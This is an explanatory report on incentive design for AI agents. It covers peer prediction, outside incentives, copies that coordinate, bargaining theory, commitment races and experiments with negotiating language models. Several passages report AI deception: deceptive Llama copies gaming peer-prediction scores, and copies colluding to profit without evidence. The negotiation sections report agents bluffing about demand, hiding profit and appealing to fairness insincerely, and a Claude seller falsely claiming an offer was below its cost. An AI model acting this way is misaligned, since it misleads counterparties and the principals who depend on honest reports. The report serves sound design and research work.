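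In the main experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, and this lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, supplied the answers that were scored. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the training never used the correct answers. The expert, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters.

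The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on ratings from a judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters. In a separate test, judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself and so relies more on the participant's answer, which means the participant loses more reward for a misleading answer.

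A stronger expert can make the scores worse. The correlation between scores and whether answers were correct was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, while a judge of the same size reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A designer should therefore test the method on questions with known answers before relying on it for others, and use a capable, trustworthy judge where one exists.

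These experiments tested whether models gave false answers, not whether they left out evidence. In theory, the method also penalises uninformative answers, because they help the expert less. That would need a separate test on agents with private documents.

### Bonuses, thresholds and lotteries

Most guarantees for peer prediction concern the average score, so they apply to the reward only if it rises linearly with the score. A bonus paid only above a threshold does not. For example, suppose a rule pays two agents for giving the same answer, in inverse proportion to how common that answer is. If honest agents each say "late" 20% of the time, and both say it 12% of the time, a match on "late" pays 5 and a match on "on time" pays 1.25.

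An honest agent scores 1.5 on average, while one that always says "late" averages only 1. But the agent that always says "late" gets the top score of 5 in 20% of cases, compared with 12% for the honest agent. If the sponsor pays a bonus only for a score of 5, an agent does better by lying.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness, which requires an honest agent to be at least as likely as a dishonest one to score at or above any given threshold. Honesty is then the best strategy under any reward that rises with the score, linear or not. They find that no existing peer-prediction method meets this standard without strong assumptions about the signals.

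A lottery can fix this, as it did for contests. The sponsor rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of winning a fixed prize. In the example, an honest agent wins 30% of the time and an agent that always says "late" wins 20%. Because there are only two possible results, no threshold can favour the dishonest agent.

The lottery adds noise, so the payment reflects an agent's effort less precisely. Splitting the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision. Zhang and colleagues found a more precise method for yes-or-no answers, called enforced agreement. The sponsor fixes in advance how many answers of each kind to score. If Alice says "on time" too often, the sponsor changes some of those answers at random, so she gains nothing by favouring the common answer. The guarantee does not cover questions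 with more than two possible answers.

In training, Qiu and colleagues used peer-prediction scores only to rank answers, so their proof about average scores does not strictly cover their method.

### Agents with a stake in the decision

An agent may care more about what the sponsor does with a forecast than about the payment for it. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) describes a health agency that uses a market forecast of the flu season to decide how many vaccines to buy. A vaccine seller gains from a high forecast, whatever its own evidence shows.

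In their model, Alice reports once, Bob reports after her, and Alice receives an extra payoff that rises with the final forecast. Suppose they have the two 80% signals, and Alice receives three times the final probability in addition to her market payment. If her evidence is unfavourable, her honest report is 0.2. Reporting 0.8 instead would lower her expected market payment by 0.83, but if Bob believed her, it would raise the average final forecast from 0.20 to 0.64 and her expected extra payoff by 1.32. Bob cannot trust a report of 0.8, because Alice would gain by making it even when her evidence is unfavourable.

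Bob can trust a report of 0.9 because it would cost Alice 1.36 if her evidence were unfavourable, which is more than she could gain. If her evidence is favourable, exaggerating to 0.9 costs her only 0.04. Bob can therefore infer what she saw, and the final forecast contains both signals. Chen and colleagues show that such equilibria exist in many cases where everyone knows about the stake, though in other equilibria Alice's report loses information.

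If Bob is unsure whether Alice has a stake, and the stake is large enough, no equilibrium reveals all the evidence. A high report might come from a disinterested agent with good evidence or from an interested one with bad evidence. The sponsor should therefore require agents and their owners to declare their interests, and share these declarations with the other agents. The sponsor can also raise the market payments. In the example, raising them by 60% would make it unprofitable for Alice to report 0.8 when her evidence is unfavourable.

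Evidence from human traders is less alarming than the theory. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market in which Hanson and colleagues gave half the traders a bonus for high prices. Those traders tried to push prices up, but the others accepted trades at lower prices, and prices were no less accurate as a result. In the 1999 Berlin state election, a party urged its members to buy its contracts, but this changed the price only temporarily. Both markets had many traders who could correct the price. A company with three forecasting agents, one of which also manages the product launch, has less protection against manipulation.

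### Copies that coordinate their reports

An equilibrium ensures only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Copies of one model may change strategies together, even without communicating, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. An owner who enters several agents can also give them all the same instructions.

The harm this causes depends on the payment rule. In the winner-takes-all contest above, an owner with two entries could always beat eight honest rivals by reporting 100% with one and 0% with the other. Under Witkowski and colleagues' lottery, false reports would lower the two entries' combined chance of winning, but each additional entry would still raise the owner's chance, so the sponsor should limit entries per owner.

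Common ownership can even help under the market scoring rule. If one owner controlled both Alice and Bob in the "both heads" case, making Alice wait would not increase the pair's total payment, which depends only on the opening and closing forecasts.

Peer prediction is far more vulnerable to deceptive agents, because the sponsor judges the agents against a standard they supply themselves. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four Llama copies with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Deceptive copies scored lower than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest copies usually still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

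The self-resolving market has a similar weakness. Suppose the market opens at 0.5 and all the agents are copies that report 0.99 regardless of the evidence. The first copy earns 0.637, close to the maximum of 0.693, because the final forecast matches its report. Later copies earn nothing for repeating the forecast, as Srinivasan and colleagues' argument implies, but an owner who collects all the copies' earnings still profits without any evidence.

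A sponsor can make this harder by drawing peers from different developers and owners or, as Srinivasan and colleagues suggest, by ending the market with agents it trusts. If finding the answers is expensive but possible, it can also check a random tenth of the questions, pay only for those and multiply the payments by ten. Copies that report 0.99 on questions with even odds would then lose 1.61 per question on average. But the payments would vary more, so agents instructed to avoid risk might stop reporting.

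## Why hidden valuations delay or prevent agreements

A forecasting sponsor can pay agents to reveal what they know, but two bargainers usually have no sponsor, and each can expect worse terms if it reveals how much it wants the deal. The effect of this secrecy is easiest to see by starting with a negotiation in which neither side has secrets.

### Bargaining without secrets

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two bargainers who take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum, say $100. Whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, and they may continue indefinitely. Both know everything about the situation, including each other's discount factor, d.

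Suppose d is 0.9 for both, and let x be the share that a proposer gets. A responder that rejects an offer becomes the proposer one round later, so rejecting is worth 0.9x. The proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − 0.9x, so x = 1/1.9 = 52.6%.

The general formula is 1/(1 + d). The responder accepts $47.40 immediately, because $52.60 one round later is worth no more.

No other division is possible in a perfect equilibrium. Let M be the highest share a proposer can get in any such equilibrium and m the lowest. A responder always accepts more than dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. A responder never accepts less than dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. Subtracting gives M − m ≤ d(M − m), and since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

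If the discount factors differ, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is its own factor and d₂ the other side's. A bargainer with a factor of 0.9 gets 94% when it proposes first to one with a factor of 0.4. If the less patient bargainer proposes first, it gets only 16%. The division is even more lopsided if each round costs a fixed amount instead. The first proposer gets everything if its cost per round is lower than the other side's. If its cost is higher, it gets an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round.

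In all these cases the bargainers agree in the first round. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti note in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* (2011) that immediate agreement fits badly with strikes and long haggling over prices, which led economists to look at private information as a cause of delay. But *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that even fully informed bargainers may delay if they are patient and their actions during the dispute affect what both earn in the meantime, as when a union decides each week whether to strike.

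### Why some worthwhile deals must fail

Now suppose that the seller alone knows what the item is worth to it (its cost) and the buyer alone knows what the item is worth to it (its value). Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some worthwhile deals must then fail, under these conditions:

- One seller has a single indivisible item, and one buyer may pay money for it. Both are indifferent to risk.
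- The cost and the value are independent. Each side knows the range and the probabilities of the other's valuation, and every amount within the range is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Either side can refuse to take part if, given its own valuation, it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their valuations, work out what each would have done in that game and impose the outcome. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, so the theorem only has to be proved for procedures in which both sides report honestly.

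Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value can each be anything from $0 to $100, with all amounts equally likely. If the two traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v/100. A buyer whose value was $1 higher could behave the same way and gain an extra $1 whenever it traded. The buyer's expected gain must therefore rise with v at a rate of v/100, which adds up to v²/200, or $16.67 on average over all values. The same reasoning gives the seller an average gain of $16.67. But trade creates only $16.67 in total on average, so an outsider would have to supply the other $16.67.

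The result holds only under certain conditions. If the seller's cost were never above $40 and the buyer's value never below $60, a fixed price of $50 would produce every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with gaps in the ranges, where the cost is equally likely to be $1 or $4 and the value is equally likely to be $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile deal, but it no longer does if there is even a small chance of every amount in between. A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, adds that the result can fail if the parties can trade any quantity instead of a single item.

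### The best that two secretive bargainers can do

Myerson and Satterthwaite use the same uniform case, with valuations from $0 to $100, to find out how much trade is possible. They consider a simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had already solved, in which the buyer and seller name prices at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, they don't trade.

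In the equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + $25 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + $8.33. The seller's ask balances two effects. If it asks for $1 more, it gets 50 cents more in every deal that still happens, but it loses the deals with buyers who would have bid just enough. Bids are spread evenly between $8.33 and $75, so the best ask, a, satisfies

(75 − a)/2 = a − c,

which gives a = 2c/3 + 25. The buyer's bid follows in the same way.

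A seller with a cost of $40 therefore asks for $51.67, and a buyer with a value of $60 bids $48.33. They don't trade, although a deal would have gained them $20 in total. Trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, a quarter of the range.

| | Every worthwhile deal happens | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 50% | 28% |
| Average gain per deal | $33.33 | $50.00 |
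| Average gain per pair of bargainers | $16.67 | $14.06 |

The gain per pair falls from 1/6 to 9/64 of the range. The bargainers lose 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total gain, because the failed deals are the least valuable. In a market such as Anthropic's Project Deal, an operator who counts only completed deals can't tell how many worthwhile ones failed.

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other procedure can beat $14.06 in this case. Adding messages, rounds or a mediator would not help unless the change removed one of the theorem's conditions. A subsidy would remove one, but it would have to be at least $16.67 per pair to recover $2.60 of lost gains. The same game also has a worse equilibrium, in which every buyer bids $0 and every seller asks for $100, so nobody trades.

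### Delay as evidence of a low value

A buyer can try to show that it places a low value on a good by waiting to agree. This is convincing because a buyer that has more to gain from the deal loses more by waiting. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) developed this idea.

In a simplified version, a seller has an item that costs it nothing, and the buyer's value is $100 or $50. If the seller knew the buyer's value, they would split the gain equally and trade at $50 or $25. A high-value buyer would therefore like to pretend its value is low and pay $25. Suppose a gain keeps 90% of its value for each day of delay. The high-value buyer earns $50 by trading immediately. Pretending would earn it $75, but a four-day delay reduces that to $49.20, so it does better to trade immediately. A buyer that has waited four days must therefore have the low value, and the seller accepts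 $25, but the delay has removed about a third of the gain from the deal.

Admati and Perry found that such delays can persist even when the bargainers could exchange offers almost instantly. In their model, a bargainer chooses how long to wait before replying, and the other side cannot improve its offer in the meantime. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended the analysis to bargaining where both sides have private valuations. In the equilibrium he constructed, more eager bargainers make offers sooner, and every worthwhile deal eventually happens, but only after a costly delay.

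Such delay doesn't overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit. If both sides discount at the same rate, a deal that loses half its value through delay is worth the same on average as an immediate deal that happens half the time. So in the uniform case, the average gain after discounting still can't exceed $14.06.

### Why rapid offers can remove the delay

By contrast, the economist Ronald Coase predicted in 1972 that a seller and buyer will agree almost immediately if the seller can make new offers in quick succession. The seller competes with its own future prices, because the buyer expects it to lower them, so it has to start with a low price.

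Suppose the same seller faces a market where 60% of buyers value the item at $100 and the rest at $50. If the seller could commit to one price, it would ask for $100 and earn $60 on average, but 40% of buyers wouldn't buy. Without that commitment, it will cut its price to $50 after a rejection. A high-value buyer can therefore gain $50 by waiting one round. If d is 0.9, that gain is worth $45 now, so the buyer won't pay more than $55 today. The seller therefore asks for $55 and then $50, and earns $51 on average. If the next offer were seconds away and d were 0.99, the opening price would be $50.50.

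Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved a version of this conjecture in 1986. It applies when only the buyer's value is hidden, the seller makes all the offers and cannot commit to a price, and the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's cost. If the lowest value may equal the cost, the proof also requires the buyer to decide which prices to accept by a fixed rule that does not depend on what happened earlier.

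Software agents can exchange offers within seconds, which should help them reach agreement, but the other conditions depend on the marketplace's design. A marketplace that lets the seller's agent revise its price while the buyer is silent is closer to Coase's case. If the seller has to wait for a reply, the buyer can stay silent to signal a low value.

### Moving first by commitment

As Thomas Schelling argued, a bargainer can also gain by giving up its freedom to compromise. If a seller binds itself to accept nothing below $90 for an item that the buyer values at $100, the buyer must choose between gaining at most $10 and gaining nothing. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the commitment works only if the other side believes it, and cites Abreu and Gul (2000) for the finding that reputation can sustain wasteful delay in bargaining.

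Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that the first mover can lose its advantage if the other side observes its move with even slight noise.

Suppose a seller can spend $1 on software that prevents its agent from accepting less than $80. The item costs the seller nothing and is worth $100 to the buyer, who makes a single offer of either $50 or $80. Without the software, the agent would accept either offer. If the buyer can see whether the agent has the software, it offers $80 when the agent has it and $50 when it doesn't. The seller therefore earns $79 with the software, after paying for it, instead of $50.

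Now suppose the buyer's information about the agent is wrong 1% of the time. If the buyer is certain that the owner binds its agent, it will dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error and offer $80. But then the owner can save $1 by leaving the agent unbound, so the buyer's certainty is mistaken. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, the owner doesn't bind the agent and the buyer offers $50 whatever it sees.

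Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that there is also an equilibrium where the players randomise and the first mover keeps nearly all of its advantage. In the example, the owner binds its agent 99.3% of the time. A buyer that sees signs of an unbound agent still offers $80 96.5% of the time, and the seller earns $78.97 on average. Maggi (1999) showed that private information can also restore the value of commitment. If the first mover's best action depends on something only it knows, the other side can't predict that action and has to rely on what it observes. In a laboratory test by Huck and Müller (2000), first movers largely kept their advantage when the noise was small.

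The replies weaken Bagwell's conclusion for bargainers with hidden valuations, because these bargainers have private information. But his argument is still a reason to make any permitted commitment easy to verify. Otherwise, bargainers may spend resources on commitments that the other side ignores.

### Binding oneself too soon

If commitment gives an advantage, both sides may want to commit before they know what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents which care only about future consequences will have this incentive. Such an agent gives in to a commitment once it learns of it, so an agent that commits early can control the behaviour of one that commits later. "Early" here means before learning about the other side's commitment, regardless of the actual time. Two agents can therefore both commit early, and their demands may be incompatible.

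Suppose two agents can split $100, and each secretly decides whether to commit to a demand. If neither does, each gets $50. If only one does, the other accepts what is left. If both do, there is no deal. The table shows the equilibrium in which both agents use the same strategy.

| Demand that an agent can bind itself to | How often each agent binds itself | Negotiations that fail | Average payoff to each |
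|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48 |
| $90 | 80% | 64% | $18 |

The option to make a greedier demand leaves both agents far worse off.

Kokotajlo considers advanced AI systems that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. In one of his examples, two systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently and end up in conflict. He says he is not certain that this is a big problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly describes credible commitments as "dual-use" because they can support cooperation but also extortion and brinkmanship.

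One possible defence is to make aggressive demands unprofitable without always refusing them. An agent that considers $5 out of $10 fair could accept a demand for $6 slightly less than five-sixths of the time. The other side would then expect slightly less than $5 from demanding $6, so it would have no reason to demand $6 instead of $5. About one deal in six would still fail if the other side sincerely considered $6 fair, and the defence works only if the other side learns of the policy before making its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a more general solution in 2025, but its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

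A marketplace, unlike agents meeting without any rules, can require a waiting period before commitments become binding and let agents withdraw once they have seen the others' commitments. Agents might then compete to decide last, so the marketplace would also have to set the order in which they can withdraw.

### How long language models haggle

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared language models with an equilibrium in 9,840 negotiations. A seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for $60. Both knew the prices and both discount factors, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). They took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with a short message, for up to ten rounds. Every pair could make a worthwhile deal because the resale price was always above the cost, so the experiment tests for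 delay more than for the lost deals that Myerson and Satterthwaite predict.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The main comparison with the equilibrium used 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Rounds to agree | Share of possible gain, ignoring delay | Share of possible gain, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
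| All nine models | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Three strongest | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Three weakest | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

The models agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations, mostly on good terms, but took more than twice as long as the equilibrium predicts. Depending on the discount factors, they lost 21% to 34% of the possible gain to delay. Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test that shows what delay would cost if each round were as expensive as the prompt claimed. A round of messages takes only seconds, so the percentages don't measure what a company would lose.

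The strongest models found better terms than the weakest but lost that advantage by taking longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max obtained 98.7% of the possible gain before discounting and 50.8% after it, the lowest discounted figure of the nine models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed about one round fewer and kept 76.9%.

### What patience in the prompt does

Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each of them was. As in Rubinstein's model, the more patient agent got the larger share of the gain, but the splits were closer to equal than the equilibrium predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers got 71% of the gain instead of about 91%. With the discount factors reversed, buyers got 40% instead of about 13%.

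Liang and Xu report that the factors they analysed explained only 15% of the total variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total. Results varied widely between negotiations with the same settings.

Removing discounting from the prompts lengthened the average negotiation from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 but didn't change the quality of the deals. The models therefore respond to being told that delay reduces the value of a deal.

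An owner can also prompt an agent to be more or less patient than the owner is. Liang and Xu calculated which setting would have worked best for the owner against a counterpart with a factor of 0.9. When the owner's true factor was also 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers with an accurate prompt, but five did better as buyers with a less patient one. When the owner's true factor was 0.7, exaggerating its patience helped seven of the nine models as sellers. The counterpart always saw the prompted value, so these results don't show what would happen if agents kept their patience secret or lied about it.

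### What the buyers revealed

Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify what each buyer's messages revealed about demand. The figures are average shares of a buyer's turns.

| | Truthful | Withheld | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-demand buyers | 48.2% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| Low-demand buyers | 52.1% | 46.5% | 1.4% |

High-demand buyers have more reason than low-demand buyers to hide their type, because a seller that knows their demand is high can charge them more. They were deceptive more often than low-demand buyers, but they still told the truth about as often as they withheld it. Withholding was far more common than bluffing, which the theory of forecasting markets also predicts for agents whose rivals understand their incentives.

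Agents were less candid about other matters. In 56.5% of all turns, an agent appealed to fairness while its private reasoning was purely self-interested, and in 14.1% it hid or understated its expected profit. Liang and Xu call these labels exploratory because no human checked them. An appeal to fairness can also be true even if the agent makes it for selfish reasons.

### Strategy or search?

The agents may have used the extra rounds to delay strategically in the hope of better terms, or to search for a good contract that they couldn't calculate immediately. Some of the evidence suggests strategic delay, because the sellers that held out longer obtained more. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it took 2.46 rounds and earned $931. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini took 2.03 rounds and earned $680. Negotiations with Qwen3-Max lasted more than four rounds when GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3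 Pro was the seller, but only about 2.3 when Qwen was.

Signalling hidden demand is a less likely explanation for the delay. Buyers that made the opening offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so the seller could usually infer the demand immediately. These negotiations still took 2.97 rounds on average, mostly spent arguing about the price. Low-demand buyers took longer than high-demand ones, as signalling would predict, but only by 0.2 rounds. Buyers also imitated those with the other demand level least often when they were impatient, which is when they have the most reason to do so in equilibrium.

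Limited calculation explains some of the delay. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of an offer designed to reveal the buyer's type. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high shortened negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, without significantly changing who gained. If the model's delays were strategic, more reasoning might have helped it gain more from them. But more reasoning might also have led it to account for the losses from delay, so this evidence is not decisive.

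The prompts may also have contributed. Both agents read in their prompts that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder and that the roles switch after a rejection. An agent could take this as a reason to reject a good offer just to make the next one. The proposer does have an advantage in Rubinstein's equilibrium, but the first offer already compensates the responder for giving up its turn to propose.

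Overall, the evidence fits ordinary haggling over the price better than strategic use of hidden information. The most direct test would be to repeat the negotiations with the seller knowing the buyer's demand, which none of Liang and Xu's variations did. If the agents still took about three rounds, secrecy would not be the main cause of the delay.

The answer affects whether a designer should limit the number of rounds, as Liang and Xu suggest. A limit does little harm if agents have settled the quantity and are only arguing about the price, since the price just divides the gain. It could do more harm if they still have to discover what each other wants. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on contracts with several terms, such as the rent and length of a lease, about which each side had hidden preferences.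 A tenant who wants a long lease and a landlord who dislikes vacancies can both gain from a long lease, but only if they find out that their interests match. The models usually reached agreement but often missed such gains, and the best model scored 42.3 out of 100. In negotiations like these, agents may need more rounds, or a better way to reveal their preferences, before a limit would help.

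## Deciding what bargaining agents should disclose

A designer who wants bargaining agents to reveal more about their preferences has five options. The designer can let agents say whatever they like, let them prove what they say, release only a coarse fact such as whether any deal is possible, give the exact valuations to a mediator, or let each agent disclose on condition that the other side accepts its terms. The choice affects the two sides' total gain and how they divide it. The division matters to an agent because it acts for a principal, the person or company whose money is at stake.

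### Talk that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that unverified talk conveys less as interests diverge. Suppose a supplier's agent knows how many units would suit a buyer best, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The supplier wants the buyer to order 10 more than that, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred order. If the buyer believed exact figures, the supplier would always add 10, so the buyer can't believe them. The supplier can still credibly say whether the number is above or below 30, and the buyer then orders 65 or 15. A supplier that knows the number is exactly 30 wants an order of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so a supplier with a lower or higher number does best to tell the truth. If the supplier wanted only 5 extra units, it could credibly use three categories. If it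 wanted 25 or more, it could not credibly tell the buyer anything informative.

When two agents bargain only over price, their interests are directly opposed, so a claim about costs should carry little weight. Agents sometimes believe such claims. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told the buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had just calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. It concluded privately that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller refused this too, although both would have gained from a deal at that price.

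People also tend to trust too much. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reviews earlier experiments in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts and receivers believed more than they should have.

### Why silence gives bad news away

When sellers can prove what an item is worth, buyers can take silence as a sign that its value is low. Suppose proof is free, an item is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and competing buyers pay whatever they expect it to be worth. If nobody offered proof, every item would sell for $50, so sellers of items worth more than $50 would prove it. Buyers would then expect the remaining items to be worth $25 on average, so sellers of items worth more than $25 would offer proof as well. The same reasoning lowers the value above which sellers offer proof to $12.50, then $6.25, and so on, until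 only a seller with a worthless item has nothing to gain from proof.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) established it. A designer who can make quality claims checkable may therefore not need to require disclosure. But the argument assumes that proof is free, that buyers know the seller has it, and that buyers distrust silence as much as they should.

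### What keeps agents silent

The cost of proof stops the process early. If proof costs $10 in the example, a seller with an item worth $20 nets $10 by proving its value. Without proof, items worth less than $20 sell for $10 on average, so their sellers gain nothing by offering proof.

Doubt about what the seller knows has a larger effect. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors cannot be sure the manager has any such information. Suppose a quarter of sellers in the example have no evidence. An item without proof then sells for $33.33, and sellers who can prove only a lower value keep quiet. Half of the silent sellers have no evidence, and their items are worth $50 on average. The other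 half are hiding evidence of a value that averages $16.67. A marketplace can prevent sellers from passing as uninformed by recording which documents each agent received.

A seller may also hope to have something better to show later. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn several facts over time and cares about the share price in two periods. A manager with one middling fact has a reason to wait, because a better one may arrive and the manager could then disclose only that one. In equilibrium, investors interpret later disclosures more favourably, even though the time at which the manager learns a fact is unrelated to the firm's value. A single date for submitting evidence would remove the choice of when to disclose.

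Buyers also have to know what evidence might exist. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer puts the probability of an event at 10%. A seller knows a true fact that would raise that estimate to 40%, and context that would then lower it to 20%. Suppose the buyer inspects whatever the seller offers and pays for the expected improvement in its logarithmic score. On inspection, the fact alone is worth 0.31 nats to the buyer and the fact with its context is worth 0.04, so the seller omits the context. A buyer that knew the context existed would ask for it. The paper's remedy is to let the buyer's language model also consider offers of information about the first offer before it decides what to buy.

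Sellers can sometimes commit in advance to what they will disclose, which may help or hurt the buyer. Suppose a product has a one-third chance of being good, and a buyer will buy if it is at least 50% sure the product is good. If the seller makes no commitment and can claim anything, the buyer learns nothing and never buys. If the seller can only prove the truth or stay silent, the buyer learns everything and buys a third of the time. But if the seller can commit to a test that passes every good product and half of the bad ones, a product that passes is 50% likely to be good, so the buyer buys two-thirds of the time. Commitment therefore gives the buyer more information when the seller's claims can't be checked, but less when they can.

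Fréchette and colleagues confirmed both effects in the laboratory. When senders had little power to commit, they disclosed less than predicted if claims were checkable, as in earlier experiments where receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. With full commitment, the theory predicts that senders convey the same information whether or not they can lie, but they conveyed more when they couldn't lie. Some senders acted as if they had no power to commit. A designer therefore has reason to prevent false statements even where theory suggests that doing so makes no difference.

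### Proving a limit without giving it away

Unravelling works less well for a bargainer's walk-away price, which is the fact bargainers most want to hide. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and a seller with no costs names one price. Without disclosure, the seller's best price is $50, which half of buyers accept. If a buyer proved its exact value, the seller would charge that full amount.

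Now suppose a buyer can prove that its value is below $50 without revealing the exact figure. The seller does best to ask that buyer for $25. Buyers with values between $25 and $50 get a deal they would have missed, and buyers above $50 still pay $50. The average gain rises from $12.50 to $15.63 for the buyer and from $25 to $31.25 for the seller. Coarse disclosure helps both because the seller learns that a lower price is worthwhile and the buyer still keeps some of the gain.

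### Disclosing only on conditions

Some evidence can't be made coarser. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts an example from research on war. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Country 2's army is strong with probability 0.3, and only country 2 knows whether it is. If a strong army would win a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and war costs each side 10, then country 2 expects 60 from fighting if it is strong and 20 if it is weak.

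Country 1 makes one offer. If it offered 60, country 2 would always accept, and country 1 would keep 40. If it offers 20, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 80, but a strong country 2 fights a war that is worth 20 to country 1. Country 1 offers 20 because that gives it 62 on average.

A strong country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, and country 1 would then offer 60. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2's defences. If a surprise attack there took another 15 from country 2, it would end up with 45 and would rather fight. An AI agent could face the same problem if it could prove something only by showing its full source code or neural network parameters.

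The solution is conditional disclosure, a binding commitment to reveal information only if the other side meets stated conditions. Country 2 could agree to admit inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 65 to a strong opponent and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 65 instead of 60, and country 1 keeps 35 instead of the 20 it expected from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, model this with commitment devices. Each agent submits a device that examines the others' devices and then decides what the agent will do and whom it will tell. In the equilibrium they construct, the devices work as follows:

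1. A device discloses its agent's private information to every agent that submitted the agreed device.
2. If all agents submitted it, they carry out the agreed deal, which can depend on everything they have disclosed.
3. If one agent submitted something else, the others tell it nothing, share their information among themselves and take the actions that hurt it most.

By the theorem, an outcome can be an equilibrium of this game if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational. An outcome is feasible if some joint plan would produce it when everyone's information is known. It is interim individually rational if each agent, knowing only its own information, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and told it nothing. Outcomes in which every worthwhile deal happens can meet both conditions. They avoid the loss of worthwhile deals that Myerson and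 Satterthwaite proved, because agents here can withhold their valuations but can't lie about them.

The theorem does not guarantee that agents will settle on a good equilibrium. Many outcomes satisfy the conditions, and agents with different ideas of fairness could still commit to incompatible terms, as in a commitment race.

A device that recognises only exact copies of itself would also fail against a slightly different program designed to do the same thing. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that runs the other agent's program to see whether it would disclose and cooperate. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, the program has a small probability of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally. A cheating agent can exploit this, but by their formula, a 1% probability limits its gain to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

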